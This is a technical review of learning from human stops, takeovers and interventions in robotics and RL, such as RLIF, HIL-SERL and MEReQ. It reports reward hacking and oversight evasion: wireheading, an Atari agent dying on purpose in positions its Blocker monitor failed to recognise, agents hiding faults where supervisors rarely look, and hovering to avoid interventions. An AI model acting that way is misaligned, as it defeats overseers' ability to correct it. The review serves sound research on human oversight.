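*Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes two other ways to interpret the same kind of feedback. In one, the learner for a simulated prosthetic arm had no model of the trainer and simply maximised the total human reward. The other, policy shaping, treats each piece of feedback as a label for whether an action was optimal. MacGlashan and colleagues report that treating feedback as a reward to maximise often leads to positive reward cycles, in which the learner repeats a loop because it keeps earning praise.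 For example, a delivery robot praised for passing a nurses' station quietly might circle the station all day. Stops cannot cause this problem because they never add to the reward, but they could lead the robot to idle in the depot to avoid being stopped.

### Treating a programmed reward as evidence

In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell applies the same reasoning to reward signals in general. He argues that an environment cannot give a robot actual reward, only information about it. When a person sends a reward signal, the number they choose is possibly noisy evidence of what they want.

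Russell gives two reasons why ordinary reinforcement learning on numbers sent by a person would not be enough. People may be unable to put an accurate number even on something they have just seen. And because the person is part of the robot's environment, the robot could increase its reward by influencing them to send higher numbers, a problem called wireheading. If the robot treats the numbers only as evidence of what the person wants, tampering with them just leaves it less well informed. Russell considers this enough to avoid wireheading. Everitt and Hutter (2016) also proposed an agent that uses the reward signal to learn what is valuable, but they added a constraint on its actions to remove the incentive to tamper.

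Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, extend the argument to reward functions that programmers write in advance. Programmers usually test a reward function in a few environments and keep it if the robot behaves well there. The reward function is therefore good evidence about what they want in those environments and poor evidence about anything the environments lacked. In their model, the probability that a programmer with the intended objective *r*\* writes the reward function *r̃* is

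P(*r̃* | *r*\*) ∝ exp(β · E[*r*\*(ξ)])

where ξ is the path the robot takes in the test environment when it follows *r̃*, and E denotes an average over such paths. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with a choice set made up of all the reward functions the programmer could have written. If the hospital's programmers tested their robot only on dry floors, a reward function with a penalty for water would have produced the same deliveries. The robot should conclude that it doesn't know whether water matters. A stop at the first puddle can then help settle the question.

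Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulation. The robot's reward function was designed for a world of dirt, grass and targets, but its new world also contained lava. Robots that took the reward function literally often drove into the lava. Robots that treated it as evidence of the intended objective, and planned for the worst plausible one, mostly avoided the lava, even when they had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could mistake it for a target. The experimenters generated every reward function with their own procedure, so the study does not show whether real programmers make the mistakes assumed in the model.

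A cautious robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Caution also needs a reference point. Adding the same constant to the value of every path does not change behaviour, so the evidence cannot fix the constant, but the constant can determine which candidate looks worst. Dylan Hadfield-Menell told the interviewer Daniel Filan that his first attempt at cautious planning failed completely for this reason. The solution was to choose a point on which all the candidates agree, and this choice determines what the robot does when it is unsure. For instance, if all the candidates give the starting position a value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. With a stop, halting already serves as the reference point, so the constant cancels.

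A stop and a reward differ in how the learner interprets them. The learner can treat a programmer's formula, a trainer's −1 or a press of the stop button as evidence about an objective, and can also treat each as a number to maximise. A stop doesn't come with a number, so someone has to assign one before the learner can use it this second way.

### The case for taking rewards literally

A robot can optimize a literal reward without a model of people, so errors in such a model can't mislead it. Jeon and colleagues concede that a robot with the wrong model of people may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand. A literal reward also has a clear optimum, which makes a system easier to reason about. Filan says that Emacs, a text editor that does exactly what he types, is much more predictable than Google, which tries to guess what he means. Hadfield-Menell replies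 that on complex tasks, predictable behavior is often predictably bad.

An explicit reward is also easy to audit, because anyone can calculate the reward for a particular outcome. Knox and colleagues did this for research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning and examined 10 of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. Nine of the 10 gave enough information to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that ended in a crash a higher score.

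They then asked how often a car could crash before its reward function favoured leaving it parked. If G is the total reward for a trip and *p* is the chance of completing it safely, the break-even point satisfies

G(parked) = *p* · G(success) + (1 − *p*) · G(crash)

For a delivery robot that earns 0 for staying in the depot, 10 for a delivery and −20 for a crash, *p* is two thirds. This reward function would favour sending out any robot that crashed on fewer than one trip in three. The penalty would have to be about 100,000 points for the function to favour sending out only robots that crashed on fewer than one trip in 10,000.

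Under even the strictest of the nine driving rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Small penalties can also be justified, since a learner that loses too much from each crash may learn not to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

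In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function also rewarded driving habits instead of results, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane or penalising it for changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their reward functions used trial and error, adjusting the numbers until the car behaved acceptably. The finished reward function therefore looks more like the evidence that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, reliable mainly in the situations its designers tried, than like a definition of good driving.

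These errors were found because the reward functions were explicit and could be checked. An inferred objective can be tested the same way once the system has expressed it as a reward function. Knox and colleagues recommend doing so because there is no apparent way to fully evaluate a learned reward function without already knowing the true one. The parked-car test also closely resembles the comparison behind a stop. A safety driver who stopped the car just before the crash would have provided evidence about the comparison that seven of the nine reward functions got wrong.

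## Training on the stop as if it were a reward

Several systems train on stops directly, without inferring an objective from them. If the reward depended only on stops, a delivery robot could idle in the depot without penalty. Most of these systems did useful work because something besides the stops also defined the task.

### Blocking an action and adding a penalty

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to train game-playing agents that never took an action their supervisor found unacceptable. The supervisor watched every frame of an Atari game, slowed down enough for a person to react. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the supervisor substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of the game's reward. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to predict which actions the supervisor would block. After about four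 and a half hours, the Blocker replaced the supervisor and the game ran at full speed.

The researchers defined a catastrophe as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

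Saunders and colleagues also tested the penalty without the blocking. After the human phase, this agent still lost points for every catastrophe, but nothing prevented it from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The agent caused far fewer catastrophes than one with no oversight, but it never stopped causing them. In Pong, even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers froze the network, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 per game to 0.003, and they fell to zero when the frozen agent also always took its most probable action. The researchers attribute the continued catastrophes to forgetting. An agent that stays away from the bottom of the screen gets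 no more penalties there, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned.

In Road Runner, the stops conflicted with the game's own reward. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats the easy first level instead of struggling with the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, which is presumably why the Blocker let it through. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

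The supervisor's time is the main obstacle to using this method on harder tasks. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = (seconds per observation) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted only about one catastrophe per 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days.

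Every blocked action also received the same penalty, however bad the action was. Waytowich, Goecks and Lawhern (2018), in *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction*, proposed computing the reward from the degree of the intervention instead, but did not test the idea.

### Distance driven before a takeover

A stop can reduce an agent's total reward without an explicit penalty. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) rewarded a small electric car for its forward speed and ended the episode when the safety driver took over. The takeover carried no penalty itself, but the car lost whatever reward it would have earned by driving on. A parked car earned nothing, so this reward gave the car no incentive to idle.

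The researchers describe the value of a state as the average distance the car will travel before an intervention, which is only roughly true with their discount factor of 0.9. At a steady speed, the value equals ten steps of travel even if nobody ever intervenes, and a takeover 50 steps ahead lowers it by about half a percent, so the car in effect learned to avoid near-term takeovers.

That was enough for the task, which was to stay in lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road at no more than 10 km/h. A car that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 takeovers to cover the road. The best learner, which worked from compressed camera images, drove the whole road without a takeover after 11 episodes and 15 minutes of training. A learner that used the raw images trained for 37 minutes and still needed one takeover.

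The safety driver also had an "undo" command, which discarded an episode and restored the network to its earlier state. Drivers used it after stopping the car for a reason other than its driving, most often because someone else wanted to use the road. The algorithm had no model of the supervisor, so it relied on the safety driver to interpret each stop.

Kendall and colleagues worried that a car trained this way might avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain. A turn adds little distance but a lot of risk, so a car that can choose its route earns more reward by going straight on. Their road had no junctions, so the experiment could not show whether this would happen. They suggest making the reward depend on the navigation command, so that it takes the destination into account again. They also note that the training signal weakens as the car improves, because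 takeovers become rare.

In *LaND*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) removed the destination from the reward. They argue that a robot that learns to avoid disengagement will do the desired task without needing to know what the task is. Their small wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person disengaged it when it hit an obstacle, entered the street or turned into a driveway, or was about to do any of these. The person then steered it back onto the pavement and restarted it. The data covered 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 disengagements, or about one every nine metres.

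LaND treats a stop as something to predict. A neural network takes the current camera image and a sequence of planned steering commands, and outputs the probability that the person will have disengaged the robot at each future step. A planner then compares many possible sequences and picks the one with the lowest cost:

cost = Σₕ (*d*ₕ + α · ‖*a*ₕ − *g*‖²)

Here *d*ₕ is the predicted probability of disengagement at step *h*, *a*ₕ is the steering command, *g* is the desired heading, and α sets how much the heading matters. The robot carries out the first command and plans again. The network learns to predict that a disengaged robot will stay disengaged whatever it does next, so the planner penalizes a plan more if it leads to an early stop than a late one.

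On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, LaND drove an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement, compared with 13.4 metres for behaviour cloning and 2.0 metres for a version of Kendall and colleagues' algorithm with a reward of −1 for each disengagement and 0 otherwise. The last figure is not a fair measure of that algorithm, because Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild it without the original code and trained it on a fixed dataset, whereas the original learned from its own driving. Still, all three methods used the same data, so the result suggests that predicting disengagements and planning around them can produce much better driving from a log than penalising each one with a reward of −1.

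Fine-tuning LaND on data from another 1.3 kilometres of pavement raised its average distance before a disengagement on that same stretch from 101 to 218 metres. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the route.

Kahn and colleagues set α to zero because their routes had no junctions, which left avoiding disengagement as the robot's only objective. The robot still made progress along the pavement, partly because the planner controlled only the steering and could not stop it. Turning in circles on a wide stretch of pavement would also have avoided all three kinds of failure. The requirement to move came from the designers rather than from the disengagements.

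### RLIF: a reward made only of interventions

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) ran reinforcement learning using only a reward derived from interventions. RLIF (reinforcement learning via intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the last step before the supervisor intervenes and 0 to every other step. The supervisor can then control the robot for a few steps before handing it back, and the algorithm trains on those steps too.

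People often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, and the method relies on this. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while one that loses reward for the steps before the intervention can learn to stay out of such situations.

To test this in simulation, they separated the supervisor's skill from the supervisor's judgement. Skill is the policy the supervisor follows during a takeover. Judgement is a value function, *Q*ref, which the supervisor uses to compare the robot's action with their own. The probability of an intervention in state *s* is

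*p*, if *Q*ref(*s*, supervisor's action) > *Q*ref(*s*, robot's action) + δ
1 − *p*, otherwise

The intervention threshold δ is how much worse the robot's action must be than the supervisor's own before the supervisor intervenes. With *p* at 0.95, the supervisor misses one mistake in 20 and intervenes needlessly on one good step in 20. In practice the threshold was relative, and the supervisor normally intervened when the robot's action was worth less than 97 percent of their own.

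The main comparison was with HG-DAgger, an imitation method in which the supervisor takes over at will and the robot learns to copy the supervisor's actions. The table shows scores for a simulated two-legged walker, scaled so that a near-optimal expert scores 100.

| Supervisor's own score | RLIF, interventions timed by value | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random interventions on 85% of steps |
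|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 113 |
| About 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 70 |
| About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 20 |

With plenty of random interventions, HG-DAgger almost exactly matched the supervisor's score, as expected from a method that copies the supervisor. RLIF with random interventions came close to that score, although its results varied widely between runs. It likely came close partly because the −1 rewards penalize the robot's actions and not the supervisor's, so even badly timed interventions push the robot towards imitation. Only RLIF with well-timed interventions produced a robot that scored 103 when the supervisor scored 20.

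Good timing also helped in the other tasks, but the pattern was less regular. In a pen-turning task with a robotic hand, the supervisor succeeded about 10 percent of the time. The robot trained with its interventions succeeded 64 percent of the time when they were well timed and 28 percent when they were random. On a one-legged hopper, random interventions from a supervisor who scored about 40 were enough for the robot to score 104.

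The supervisor who scored 20 on the walker was unusual because it walked badly but judged walking with a value function learned from the data of an expert who scored 110. When Luo and colleagues replaced that value function with one from a walker who scored 60, the robot's score fell from 103 to 67, and with one from a walker who scored 10, it fell to 34. Skill at walking did not make up for poor judgement, since a supervisor who walked at the level of 110 but used the value function from the walker who scored 10 produced a robot that scored 79 on average, with very large differences between runs.

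The learner also started with runs from an expert dataset, ten for the walker and 50 for each of the other two tasks. These runs were all labelled with a reward of 0. The labels contain no information about the task reward, but they mark expert behaviour as free of penalties.

In two further experiments, real people supplied the interventions. A robot arm had to push a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in one and unfold a piece of cloth in the other. The operator took control by touching a 3D mouse. Training on each task needed only five imperfect demonstrations to start. The arm learned the peg task in six rounds, or about 20 minutes, and then succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold the cloth in seven rounds and succeeded in 95 percent of trials. The cloth task better shows why the method is useful, because it is hard to write a reward function for unfolding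 cloth but easy for a person to see when the arm is doing it badly.

RLIF learns to avoid interventions, which is not the same as learning the intended objective. In a small grid where the correct route was known, the robot's policy matched the best one along the path from start to goal, but its value function differed from the true one. The robot would not be guaranteed to choose well if it had to start somewhere else or weigh the route against a new penalty.

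### What the RLIF theorem guarantees

Luo and colleagues proved a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

*V*\*(μ) − *V*learned(μ) ≤ min{*V*\*(μ) − *V*ref(μ), *V*\*(μ) − *V*sup(μ)} + δε / (1 − γ)

Each *V* is the expected return under the intended objective when the task begins from its usual starting states, μ. *V*\* is the return of the best possible policy, and *V*learned is the return of the trained robot. *V*sup is the return the supervisor would get doing the task alone, and *V*ref is the return of the reference policy, whose values the supervisor uses to judge the robot. The minimum selects the better of these last two policies, so a supervisor who does the task badly but judges the robot well does no harm.

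The last term is the loss that the supervisor's tolerance allows. ε is the share of states in which the robot acts differently from the supervisor or from the reference policy, whichever share is larger. The robot can lose up to δ in each of those states without triggering an intervention, and dividing by 1 − γ adds up the losses over time. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the robot can lose at most 2 because of this tolerance.

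The corresponding limit for DAgger, the family of imitation methods that includes HG-DAgger, contains only the gap between the best policy and the supervisor's. RLIF's guarantee is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever the supervisor judges better than they act. These guarantees cover worst cases, so they don't imply that RLIF performs better on every task.

The proof replaces the reward of −1 for each intervention with +1 for each step without one, which leaves the best policy unchanged. A step that falls short by more than δ then earns 1 − *p* on average, and any other step earns *p*. If *p* is greater than one half, the policy with the highest return never falls short by more than δ. Its return therefore differs from the reference policy's and the supervisor's by at most the last term of the limit.

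The theorem depends mainly on its assumption about when supervisors intervene. The same reasoning works for a supervisor who misses 70 percent of mistakes, as long as they intervene on less than 30 percent of good steps. However, the chance of a needless intervention must be the same everywhere. If a supervisor intervenes on 10 percent of good steps near the lifts and 1 percent elsewhere, the robot can earn more reward by avoiding the lifts, even if the best route goes past them.

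The theorem also assumes that the robot can satisfy the supervisor completely, since the supervisor's own policy and the reference policy always do. When every option has a fault, training on the −1s ranks the faults by how often the supervisor reacts to them. Suppose the delivery robot must either wait in a puddle (worth −3 to the supervisor) or block a fire door (worth −10). The supervisor notices the puddle nine times in ten, but notices the fire door only one time in ten because it is out of view. Waiting in the puddle then earns −0.9 on average and blocking the door earns −0.1, so the robot learns to block the fire door.

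Real supervisors may not follow the rule, which compares single actions. The people in the Q-OIL records reacted instead to a run of disappointing steps. Supervisors also react late, and because the robot arm receives ten commands a second, the usual delay puts the −1 two to eight steps after the mistake. This delay probably did little damage. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Luo and colleagues used, an action eight steps before the penalty still receives about 92 percent of it, as long as the learner has learned that the action leads there. Passing the penalty back to earlier actions in this way may explain why the arm learned well from people whom the theorem does not describe.

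These methods all recover the intended task only as far as the timing of interventions tracks its value. The "undo" command and the simulated supervisor's excellent judgement both kept timing in line with value, but a stop button in a busy hospital has neither an undo command nor such a supervisor.

### What current systems use takeovers for

Most recent work on robot arms still uses takeovers, but no longer as the reward. The turning point was HIL-SERL, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as fitting a memory card into a motherboard. Its reward comes from a classifier that judges from camera images whether the task is complete. An operator can collect the roughly 1,200 example images for the classifier in about five minutes, so takeovers no longer have to define the task.

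A takeover in HIL-SERL carries no penalty. It gets the robot out of trouble, and the operator's actions become training data. The system keeps demonstrations in one store and the robot's own experience in another, and samples equally from both. The operator's actions go into both stores, so the learner trains on them more often than on the robot's own. After one to two and a half hours of training per task, the robot succeeded 100 percent of the time on tasks where behaviour cloning with a similar amount of human data succeeded 26 to 95 percent of the time.

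The researchers advise operators to make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. Long takeovers that end in success cause the robot to overestimate how well it is doing, especially early in training. If the operator always carries the card the last few centimetres, the robot rates those positions as promising, even though it could not have finished from them alone.

*UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, keeps HIL-SERL's learning algorithm and task reward but replaces most of the operator's work with software. A scheduler chooses between the robot's own policy, a controller that steers back towards a successful demonstration, and a task-specific program of movements and gripper commands. The scheduler receives a small penalty for using the controller or the program. The robot must also work unassisted at intervals, and these periods grow longer as it passes them.

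Over five tasks, the robot trained this way succeeded 89.67 percent of the time, and people controlled it for 0.77 percent of the training steps. With HIL-SERL, the success rate was 83.67 percent, and people were in control for 54.03 percent of the steps. The new robot still needed as much help, but almost all of it came from software. People and software together controlled it for 56 percent of the steps. Removing the task-specific program reduced the success rate to zero on both tasks where this was tested. People now intervene mainly for safety, early in training. A takeover can end an unassisted period, and the person's actions are added to the training data, but the robot's reward doesn't depend on the takeover.

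The same division of labour appears in vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained one to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and operators sometimes take over to show how to recover from a mistake. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. An action gets a positive tag if it does better than this network predicted, and the model trains on all the data with the tags as an extra input. When given the positive tag as input, the trained model behaves better than the average of its training data. On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

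In these methods, the stop does not affect the reward, but the takeover that follows may be treated specially. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts the method to humanoid robots in shops, gives every human correction a positive tag, whatever the value network predicts. This is a strong assumption about the operator's skill. *ROVE* (2026) finds that people controlling humanoids often hesitate or make mistakes, so it uses a mixture of good and bad data to learn which of their actions to keep. *BEE* (2026) predicts how a person would correct each proposed movement, and keeps the robot close to the correction only in the directions where people correct consistently. *EXPO-FT* (2026) replaces the robot's planned actions with the operator's, mainly to reduce exploration, and gets the reward from a rule, a classifier or a learned model.

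A separate success reward keeps badly timed stops from misleading these robots, but it also leaves out the information a well-timed stop could have added. Suppose an operator takes over because the arm is pressing a memory card hard enough to damage the slot. HIL-SERL stores the operator's gentler movement as an example, but its classifier only checks whether the card is in place, so an arm that later forces the card in still gets the full reward. RLIF would have recorded a reward of −1 for the pressing, but not the reason for it.

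## What the person's actions after a takeover add

A stop gives evidence that the supervisor preferred halting to the system's plan. If the supervisor takes over instead, each of their actions gives evidence of what they preferred to both halting and the plan. For example, when a supervisor takes over from an arm that is forcing a memory card into its slot, the log records the gentler movement that follows.

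In the corridor, a stop in front of the puddle left "wet floors matter" and "keep the corridor clear" tied at a probability of 0.47, with 0.06 for "only speed matters". The supervisor could instead take the joystick and drive the robot round the water to the ward, which is worth −3 if the corridor must stay clear and +1.5 under the other two objectives. If the choice set contains continuing, halting and driving round, and β = 1, this takeover raises "wet floors matter" to 0.67 and lowers "keep the corridor clear" to 0.04. "Only speed matters" rises to 0.29, because under that objective driving round is worth only half a point less than continuing. Few people would take over to get a slightly worse result, though, so a model that included the effort of driving would give this objective a lower probability.

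### Copying the supervisor

The simplest way to use a takeover is to train the learner to imitate it. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) gives the driver full control from the moment they consider the car's state unsafe until it is safe again, and adds only the actions from these recoveries to the training data. This avoids a problem with the original DAgger, in which a weighted coin toss decides at every step whether the person or the learner controls the car. People steer worse when the car responds to them only some of the time.

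Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. On a real vehicle with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road, while a behaviour-cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. They caution that the test was too short for the difference to be statistically reliable.

The method produces a policy but doesn't estimate why the driver swerved. For example, a delivery robot that had copied a supervisor's route around small puddles would have no way to decide what to do about a puddle that fills the corridor.

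HG-DAgger also learns a danger threshold from takeovers. Its policy is a group of neural networks, and it measures doubt by how much their outputs disagree. It sets the threshold from the doubt recorded when the driver took over. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started above this threshold as when it started below it. But doubt measures how unfamiliar a state is, so a robot that has driven through a hundred puddles would enter the next one with very little disagreement among its networks.

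### A push as evidence about reward weights

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug too high above a table, and someone pushes it down. Many controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm yields and then returns to its old path, and the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

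The reward for a path ξ is modeled as θ · Φ(ξ). The feature counts Φ(ξ) are totals along the path of measured quantities, such as height above the table, and θ gives each feature a weight.

A push acts at one moment, but the person probably wants more than one point of the path to change. The robot therefore spreads the push along its planned path ξ_R to guess the path the person wanted, ξ_H:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U

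Here U is the push, μ sets the size of the change, and A determines how smoothly it spreads. The robot then moves its weights towards the features of the deformed path, with a learning rate η:

θ_new = θ + η[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Finally, the robot plans a new path with the new weights and follows it. The process repeats while the person is pushing. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the update from the Boltzmann model, using an approximation that treats the robot's current path as close to the best one.

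For example, a delivery robot starts with a weight of −1 per metre travelled and 0 per metre of wet floor. Its planned path crosses 3 metres of water. A person pushes it onto a path that crosses only 1 metre of water but is half a metre longer. With η = 0.2, the weight on wet floor becomes 0.2 × (1 − 3) = −0.4, and the weight on distance becomes −1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.9. Leaving out the distance that all three paths share, the original path now scores −1.2, the pushed path scores −0.85, and a fully dry path 0.8 metres longer than the original scores −0.72. The robot therefore chooses the dry path, even though the person did not push it that far.

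The robot has also learned to give distance a little less weight, which the person may not have intended. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) note in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people often correct robots imprecisely. The paper modifies the learning to reduce such unintended changes.

In the 2017 study, ten people corrected a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. When the arm updated its weights, participants pushed with less force and for less time than when it only yielded and returned, and it came closer to the desired behaviour. Their average rating of how well the robot understood the task rose from 1.7 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale, but they did not find the robot easier to predict. The experimenters had told participants what to want, and they gave the robot only two features, which were its speed and whichever quantity was wrong.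 The study therefore shows that a robot can find the right weight for something it already measures, but it does not test whether the robot could have worked out which of many features the person cared about.

### Estimating only what the old policy gets wrong

A push changes a path that the robot is still following, but in a full takeover the person may drive for many steps, which gives inverse reinforcement learning much more data. The robot also usually does most of its job properly before anyone intervenes. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses both facts. Its method, MEReQ (Maximum-Entropy Residual-Q Inverse Reinforcement Learning), estimates the difference between the reward behind the old policy and the one the supervisor has in mind.

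It starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which gives a path ξ a probability proportional to exp(θ · f(ξ)), where f(ξ) is the vector of the path's feature counts. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with every possible path in the choice set. The most likely weights θ make the system's expected feature counts match the person's.

The obvious approach would be to cut each run into autonomous segments and takeover segments, and fit a complete reward function to the takeovers. But then the takeovers would have to show that progress is good and collisions are bad, when the old policy already drives accordingly. MEReQ instead writes the intended reward as

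*r*_intended = *r*_old + θ_R · f_R

where *r*_old is the unknown reward that the old policy maximises. The second term is the residual reward, which covers only the features *f*_R on which the supervisor and the old policy disagree. To fit its weights θ_R, the system follows the gradient of the log-likelihood of the takeovers:

gradient = Σₖ { f_R(ξₖ) − E[f_R(ξ) | θ_R] }

The first term counts features in the *k*th takeover, and the second is the count expected from a policy that is optimal under the current weights. *r*_old affects the second term by shaping that policy, but the system can run its current policy in a simulator and count the features, so it doesn't need *r*_old itself. If the supervisor spends 90 percent of the steps in the right-hand lane and the current policy spends 40 percent there, the gradient raises the weight on that lane.

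The system still has to turn the residual reward into behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning would need the full reward, including the unknown part. Residual Q-learning avoids this by assuming that the old policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*_old). The logarithm of those probabilities then gives *Q*_old, up to a constant in each state that does not affect the choice. Leaving out scaling constants, the new policy is

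π_new(*a* | *s*) ∝ π_old(*a* | *s*) · exp(*Q*_R(*s*, *a*))

where *Q*_R is the change in the Q-value that the residual reward brings about. The system learns it by repeating the update

*Q*_R(*s*, *a*) ← *r*_R(*s*, *a*) + γ E[log Σ_a′ π_old(*a*′ | *s*′) exp(*Q*_R(*s*′, *a*′))]

in which *r*_R is the residual reward, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ ranges over the actions available there. The old reward appears nowhere.

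A robot's old policy might drive through a puddle 90 percent of the time and around it 10 percent of the time. If *Q*_R is −3 for driving through and 0 for going around, the new policy drives through 31 percent of the time. The formula can only reweight actions the old policy might take, so if the old policy never goes around the puddle, the new one won't either, whatever the residual reward.

MEReQ also learns from stretches without a takeover. It adds all but a fixed fraction at the end of each autonomous segment to the takeover data, treating those steps as good enough because the supervisor let them pass. After each supervised run, the system alternates between updating the residual weights and updating the policy until the gradient is small. Training ends when the share of steps under human control falls below a threshold, such as 5 percent.

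Chen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In a highway simulator, the old policy changed lanes freely to make progress, while the supervisor wanted the car in the right-hand lane. In the other task, a robot arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal, and the supervisor wanted it to push near the base so the bottle would not tip. A trained policy with a fixed intervention rule acted as the supervisor in simulation. A human expert then supervised the same highway simulator using a keyboard and a real arm using a 3D mouse. The table shows the average number of human-controlled or expert-controlled steps needed to reduce the intervention rate to 5 percent.

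| Task | MEReQ | MEReQ without the approved stretches | Full reward, starting from the old policy | Full reward, starting from a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated supervisor | 2,252 | 1,990 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Bottle, simulated supervisor | 2,342 | 3,338 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, human supervisor | 654 | not reported | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Bottle, human supervisor | 423 | not reported | 564 | 879 |

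Estimating only the residual roughly halved the human's work on the highway task and reduced it by a quarter on the bottle task, though each figure comes from only three trials. Using the stretches the human approved helped on the bottle task but not on the highway task, where it mainly made training steadier. In simulation, MEReQ also needed fewer expert steps on average than HG-DAgger or another cloning method that gives extra weight to interventions.

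The intervention rate was again a loose measure of quality. Chen and colleagues compared bottle-pushing policies that had all reached a rate of 10 percent, using the true reward they had given the simulated supervisor. The supervisor's own policy scored −116, MEReQ −141, HG-DAgger −158 and the full-reward method that started from the old policy −214. The supervisor's rule checked only the height of the tool and the progress of the bottle, so jerky movements lowered the arm's reward without triggering a takeover.

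MEReQ also depends on someone choosing the features on which the supervisor and the old policy might differ. In the simulations, they differed on only one feature. But when the old policy is good, there is a strong case for building on its goal. *RLIF*'s reward of −1 for each intervention does not include such a goal. In a landing task in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an RLIF agent avoided interventions by staying off the ground, while RIFT, which builds on a prior policy, learned to land.

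### Using takeovers without estimating a reward

Proxy value methods also use both the rejected action and the supervisor's replacement, but they assign values to them directly. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, train a value network to output +1 for each action the supervisor takes and −1 for the action the robot would have taken in the same state. The method passes these values back to earlier steps using the standard reinforcement learning update with every reward set to zero. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a step that leads to a state where the supervisor's action has a value of 1 gets a value of about 0.9. The policy learns to choose high-value actions and to copy the supervisor.

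A wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot each learned to follow a person with 2,000 steps of interaction, or about seven minutes of supervision. In a separate corridor task, a robot using only camera and depth images avoided static obstacles in 85 percent of trials and moving people in 90 percent. Behaviour cloning with a similar amount of human data succeeded in 50 percent of trials with static obstacles and 45 percent with moving people.

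These values are not estimates of the supervisor's objective. The labels, like a fixed penalty for every stop, do not depend on how serious the mistake was.

A weaker assumption is that the supervisor's action was better than the robot's. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses this assumption to train a driving policy from takeovers. The system shows the supervisor where the car is predicted to go over the next second if it keeps its current action. If the supervisor takes over, the system records a preference for their action over the car's, both in the current state and in the next few predicted states. It then trains the policy to make the preferred action more likely than the rejected one, and also to copy the supervisor's actions.

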